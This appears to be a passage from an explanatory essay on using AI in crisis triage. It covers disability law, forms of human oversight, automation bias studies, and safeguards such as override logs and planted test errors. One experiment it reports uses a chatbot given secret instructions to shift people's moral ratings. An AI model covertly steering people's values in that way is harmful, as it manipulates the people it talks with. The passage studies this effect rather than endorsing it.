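In the United States, states and hospitals write crisis standards of care, but federal law limits what they can include. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbid discrimination against disabled people in health care. In March 2020 the health department's Office for Civil Rights warned that these protections still applied during the pandemic, and that hospitals must not deny care because of stereotypes or judgements about the worth of a disabled person's life.

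The office then settled complaints against several states. Alabama dropped an old plan that treated severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator. Utah agreed in August 2020 to stop using patients' long-term life expectancy, one of Emanuel and colleagues' criteria. In the ventilator example, this would have removed the comparison between 50 years and 12.

Some settlements changed how staff used the scores. SOFA measures consciousness partly by whether a patient can speak intelligibly, so someone with a lifelong speech disability can score as sicker than they are. Hospitals had to make reasonable adjustments for such patients, so software that applied the standard score identically to everyone would have broken the rules. Software can make the adjustment only if, before the shortage, its designers know that the disability exists and staff record it.

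In 2024 the department issued a rule under section 1557 that covered decision tools in general, including paper flowcharts as well as AI. It required hospitals and other providers covered by the law to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use disability, race, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Covering both kinds of tool avoids a weakness in SAPEA's objection, because a wronged patient has the same complaint whether the provider used a points table or a neural network.

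The department's authority is also open to dispute. Civil servants negotiated these settlements with state officials, sometimes within weeks, and no legislature voted on whether life expectancy should count. The civil servants were interpreting laws that Congress had passed long before and that mention neither ventilators nor SOFA scores. Caputo explains that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. A state that changed its triage plan to satisfy the department could still face a judge who reads the disability laws differently.

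## What does keeping a human in charge achieve?

European law calls for human oversight of AI in emergencies, as in Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. The idea is that a tool may advise while someone with a mandate decides. But that person needs enough time and information to reject the tool's advice, and must sometimes do so.

### In, on or out of the loop

SAPEA distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action, and a person must approve it before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, the system acts without routine supervision, though people can usually switch it off. In a flood, a coordinator might approve every boat's destination under the first arrangement, watch software send the boats and redirect one when necessary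 under the second, or find out afterwards where they went under the third.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets the objectives and reviews overall results. It also describes how human control fails. People who must approve many decisions start to rubber-stamp them, people who only watch lose concentration, and people who review totals notice harm to individuals late. It recommends combining these forms of oversight and keeping case-by-case approval for high-stakes decisions and those that affect vulnerable people.

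Approving each case takes time that an emergency may not allow. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American intensive-care doctors spent a median of 106 seconds on each difficult written case. If 300 people called for rescue and five dispatchers each spent that long on 60 calls, the last callers would wait an hour and 46 minutes for a decision. At ten seconds a call they would wait ten minutes, but a dispatcher could do little more than click "approve".

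Researchers have studied how much control people need over weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems. For crisis management, SAPEA found "no evidence as yet on adequate control levels" for different applications. An agency deciding how much control people should have over its flood software therefore has to rely on evidence from other fields.

### Drawing the boundary in a flood

SAPEA's proposed remedy, the moral operational design domain, comes from *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021). Makers of self-driving cars already define an operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. The paper adds moral limits to these technical ones, so a system should operate only where it both can and ought to. Its example is a hammer, which can injure someone but ought to be used only on nails.

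The table applies this test to three tasks in a flood.

| Task | Can the system do it? | Ought it to? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping damage | Usually, from satellite and drone images | Yes, if people check what the images miss |
| Ranking districts by need | It can calculate a score, but nobody can verify the score | Disputed |
| Choosing which district waits | It can produce an answer | No, unless it is applying a complete rule that people with authority adopted |

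Mapping is inside the boundary because people can check the map by visiting a street, but choosing which district waits is outside it because that requires judging whose claim is stronger.

Ranking by need is disputed because it looks like analysis, which SAPEA accepts as a task for AI, but can amount to a decision. If there are boats for only three of five districts, the ranking determines which two wait. Two reasonable methods can give nearly opposite rankings from the same data, as they did in Burkina Faso. Officials could make ranking an acceptable task for AI by choosing the method before the flood and having the software flag any district whose rank depends heavily on that choice. A coordinator would then look closely at a district that came first by one method and last by the other, and could leave the rest to the software.

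The boundary can also move during the flood. When cloud hides half the region from the satellite, the system can no longer map that half and should report the gap instead of showing the area as undamaged. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundary will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and cannot measure much of what matters. They want people, not the AI, to decide when to depart from it.

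They also argue that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A coordinator who has ten seconds and sees only the final ranking has the authority to reject it but hardly the ability. If the agency blames that coordinator for a bad ranking, it makes them a scapegoat and leaves the responsibility gap open.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a demonstration in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion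 was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment.

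Time pressure seems to make the errors larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The advice improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after bad advice. The time limit did not make these switches more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their wrong answers were further from the truth. Similarly, a coordinator under time pressure in a flood may be no more likely to accept a bad map, but may depart less from it when it is badly wrong.

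Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many demonstrations of automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their real work found a much weaker effect or none. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They could barely tell from the clinical notes which doctors had used it. This is evidence against blind copying, but the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

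Doctors can even improve on bad advice. Sivaraman and colleagues tested an AI system on complex cases, where it tended to do worse than doctors. By the standard of an expert panel, doctors who always followed its single recommended treatment would have made the best choice 32% of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation made the best choice 56% of the time, often by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one. Doctors without advice did so 47% of the time, though the difference from 56% was not statistically significant. Some doctors who saw the recommendation said it had made them think harder about the patient.

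Whether a human check makes decisions more accurate depends on how good the system already is. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one. The share of correct decisions after review is

a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's wrong answers and overturns 5% of its right ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, the review raises accuracy slightly, to 90.5%. If the system is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 94.1%, because they overturn more right answers than they correct wrong ones. As predictors improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for having a person check every estimate. This calculation does not apply to the choice of which district waits, because that choice has no agreed right answer.

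### Can advice change what people think is right?

The person in charge is supposed to contribute their own judgement to a value choice, but several experiments suggest that the tool's advice can change that judgement beforehand.

An early study, published by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in 2023, used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022 on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were for the sacrifice and some against, although the question was essentially the same. The study showed people one answer and asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing when the answer was for the sacrifice and 25% when it was against.

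The researchers then tested whether the arguments caused the effect. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), an experiment run in May 2023, they removed the reasons from some answers and attributed some answers to a human "moral advisor".

| Advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
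| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Neither the reasons given for the advice nor its source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that lets them escape it. If so, asking a triage tool to explain its recommendation will not protect a doctor's independence. By 2025, ChatGPT recognised this dilemma and declined to take sides, but a tool built to rank patients cannot avoid taking sides.

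Later work agrees that AI influences people's moral judgements but disagrees about whether giving reasons matters. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked people in Russia to judge 18 moral dilemmas after hearing answers from either what they believed was an AI system or four people posing as fellow participants. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people there think is right. An AI voice that gave a sentence or two of justification swayed people about as much as the unanimous humans did, and considerably more than an AI voice that gave only its answer. The "AI" was a set of recordings, so the experiment measured the effect of believing that a machine had spoken.

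People with military training also changed their answers after advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with a robot or human adviser. The cadets then chose, on a five-step scale, how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, in almost equal proportions for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed simply because the researchers asked again. Still, the sequence suggests that many cadets followed whichever consideration they had heard last.

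Such effects may outlast the conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and to 6.8 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more persuasive than a neutral one. It always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle by chance, but Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out this explanation.

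None of this shows that the advice made people's judgements worse. A person who changes their mind after hearing a consideration they had neglected may now judge better. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after the model offered them counterarguments. But the agency cannot count the coordinator's approval as independent support for the tool's priorities if the tool helped produce that approval. When one model advises every coordinator in a region, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged independently.

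### Skills that need practice

SAPEA's concern that staff could lose the skill of moral judgement comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In a 2015 article she compared moral skills to those of a craftsman, which machines can make obsolete. She draws on the Aristotelian tradition, in which people learn to judge well by making real choices and living with the results. If technology takes over the choices, they may never acquire the skill, or may lose it. Vallor called this moral deskilling, but thought better-designed technology could help people develop moral skills.

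The advice experiments show that advice can change people's judgements, but not whether people judge less well once the tool is gone, which is what deskilling would mean. Tossell and colleagues came closest. Their cadets had a robot or human adviser for three months, and afterwards both groups made much the same initial choices in a moral dilemma. But the advisers had helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence, not with moral choices, and the researchers did not give the cadets the dilemma before the three months began. A proper test would compare staff who had delegated hard choices to AI for months with staff who had not, by having both groups decide new cases without AI.

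The worry that doctors will lose skill by relying on AI also applies less to emergencies, because most doctors have never had to choose who gets the last ventilator and have little practice to lose. For them, exercises may matter more than whether an AI tool is present. A hospital could have staff allocate ventilators in a simulated shortage, defend their choices to colleagues, and only then see what the software would have recommended.

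### When people decide alone

The alternative to a flawed human check on AI is often human judgement with no AI, which has flaws too. Roughly 38 doctors, working without any advice, assessed each of the cases that Sivaraman and colleagues used. Between them, they picked an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 available. They presumably all wanted the patient to survive, so they disagreed about facts and methods. Doctors who must decide which patient to treat first can disagree about values as well.

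Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans shows what can happen when staff have to improvise a rule. After Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, floodwater surrounded the hospital and its generators failed. Helicopters and boats could take only a few patients at a time. The journalist Sheri Fink reconstructed the decisions in *The Deadly Choices at Memorial* (2009). Doctors sorted patients into three groups. Those who could sit up or walk left first, and those who needed more help came next. The last group was the patients doctors judged to be very ill and anyone with a do-not-resuscitate order.

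Such an order tells staff not to revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. It does not mean the patient is about to die or has agreed to be rescued last. The doctor who proposed the rule told Fink he thought these patients had the least to lose. The doctors were in effect treating the order as a sign of a poor outlook, and they had no time to check whether that was right.

Searchers later recovered 45 bodies from the hospital. Fink reported that staff had injected at least 17 patients with morphine, a sedative or both while rescuers were emptying the building. The state arrested a doctor, who said she had meant to relieve suffering, and in 2007 a grand jury declined to indict her. It took years of interviews to establish who had decided what. Software might not have done better, since with the same proxy it would have put the same patients last. But people could have inspected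 a written rule before the storm, and someone might have asked why a do-not-resuscitate order should determine a patient's place in a helicopter.

Unaided people also tend to stick with early mistakes. David Paulus and colleagues ran an exploratory experiment based on an epidemic. Analysts who noticed bias in their data often failed to correct it because they put speed first. Decision-makers then relied on the results and held to their first conclusions because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, the group's later study of the aid response in Yemen, drew on 25 interviews with managers and analysts and on 47 reports and datasets. It suggests that the demand for evidence-based decisions can amplify political bias when the evidence is already skewed.

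If cloud hides the east bank in the first satellite images of a flood, the agency may send its boats and survey teams west. The teams then report urgent need there, which adds to the evidence for ranking the west first. Software that updates its ranking from field reports would repeat the error faster. A human check is a weak defence if the coordinator also assumes that the west needs the most help. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people are more willing to act on an AI's moral verdict when it matches what they already believe.

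### Safeguards that could make control real

Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values side by side, because the cadets in their study changed their judgements with each new piece of advice. For the three flood plans discussed earlier, a screen could show who loses under each one, such as the remote villages that plan A leaves out or the people plan C fails to save. The coordinator would then have to choose who loses out, instead of approving a plan without seeing who that is.

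The sepsis experiment gives some reason for caution. Doctors who saw two or three suggested treatments made the best choice 48% of the time, about the same as doctors without advice, and some found conflicting suggestions frustrating. But those suggestions differed only on which treatment was least likely to end in death, while plans A and C reflect different views of what matters. An agency should test such a screen on its own staff under time pressure before relying on it.

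Warnings about doubtful advice can help people judge facts. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, some of it deliberately wrong. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. A similar signal could warn a coordinator that a flood map is unreliable, but it could show that the wrong district is waiting only if officials had already decided how to prioritise districts.

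Human oversight also depends on how easy it is to reject a recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a dispatcher can approve a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the form will discourage good corrections along with bad ones.

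This creates a problem for recording reasons, which is otherwise one of the most useful safeguards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a log that links a system's actions to the human decisions behind them, including those of designers and managers. Such a log would have saved investigators at Memorial much work. To keep the log from favouring the tool, an agency could ask coordinators for a reason of the same length whether they accept or reject the advice. About ten spoken words may be enough, such as "east bank first, the school has no upper floor".

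Reviewers can learn from those records afterwards. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026), a conference paper, proposes logging dissent and tracking how often people override the system. A low override rate is hard to interpret, though, because it could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Planting known errors in training exercises, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests, would help reviewers work out which is true. If staff catch only eight of 20 planted errors, their low override rate is a sign of poor checking. The same work says that overriding the system must not harm anyone's career, which is hard to guarantee where managers measure staff by how many calls they clear.

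Some reviews have to happen during the flood. An agency could break the cycle that began with the cloud by reviewing its ranking every few hours, assigning each review to someone who did not make the original ranking, and sending one survey team to a low-ranked district each time. The team will often find nothing urgent, and its boat could have been rescuing people elsewhere. But without these surveys, the agency has no way to discover that it is neglecting the east bank.

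All these measures help the person who uses the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on that person and overlooking the people the decision affects. Those people often know things the coordinator doesn't, such as that a bridge has collapsed or that 200 people are sheltering in a school. A right of appeal would let them correct the coordinator's information while boats are still available. Arguments about whether remote villages deserve more weight would have to wait, because hearing them could take longer than the rescue.

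An appeal line also favours people who can call, such as those in the one village with a working phone mast. The agency could give each district an advocate in the control room to look for evidence that the district is worse off than its rank suggests. It could also hold back one boat in ten to correct ranking errors. This reserve would delay some rescues, so the officials who set the priorities should also decide its size. Appeals are harder to arrange for ventilators. A second doctor can check within minutes whether staff entered the right blood test, but a patient who loses the ventilator because of an error may die before anyone can hear a longer appeal.
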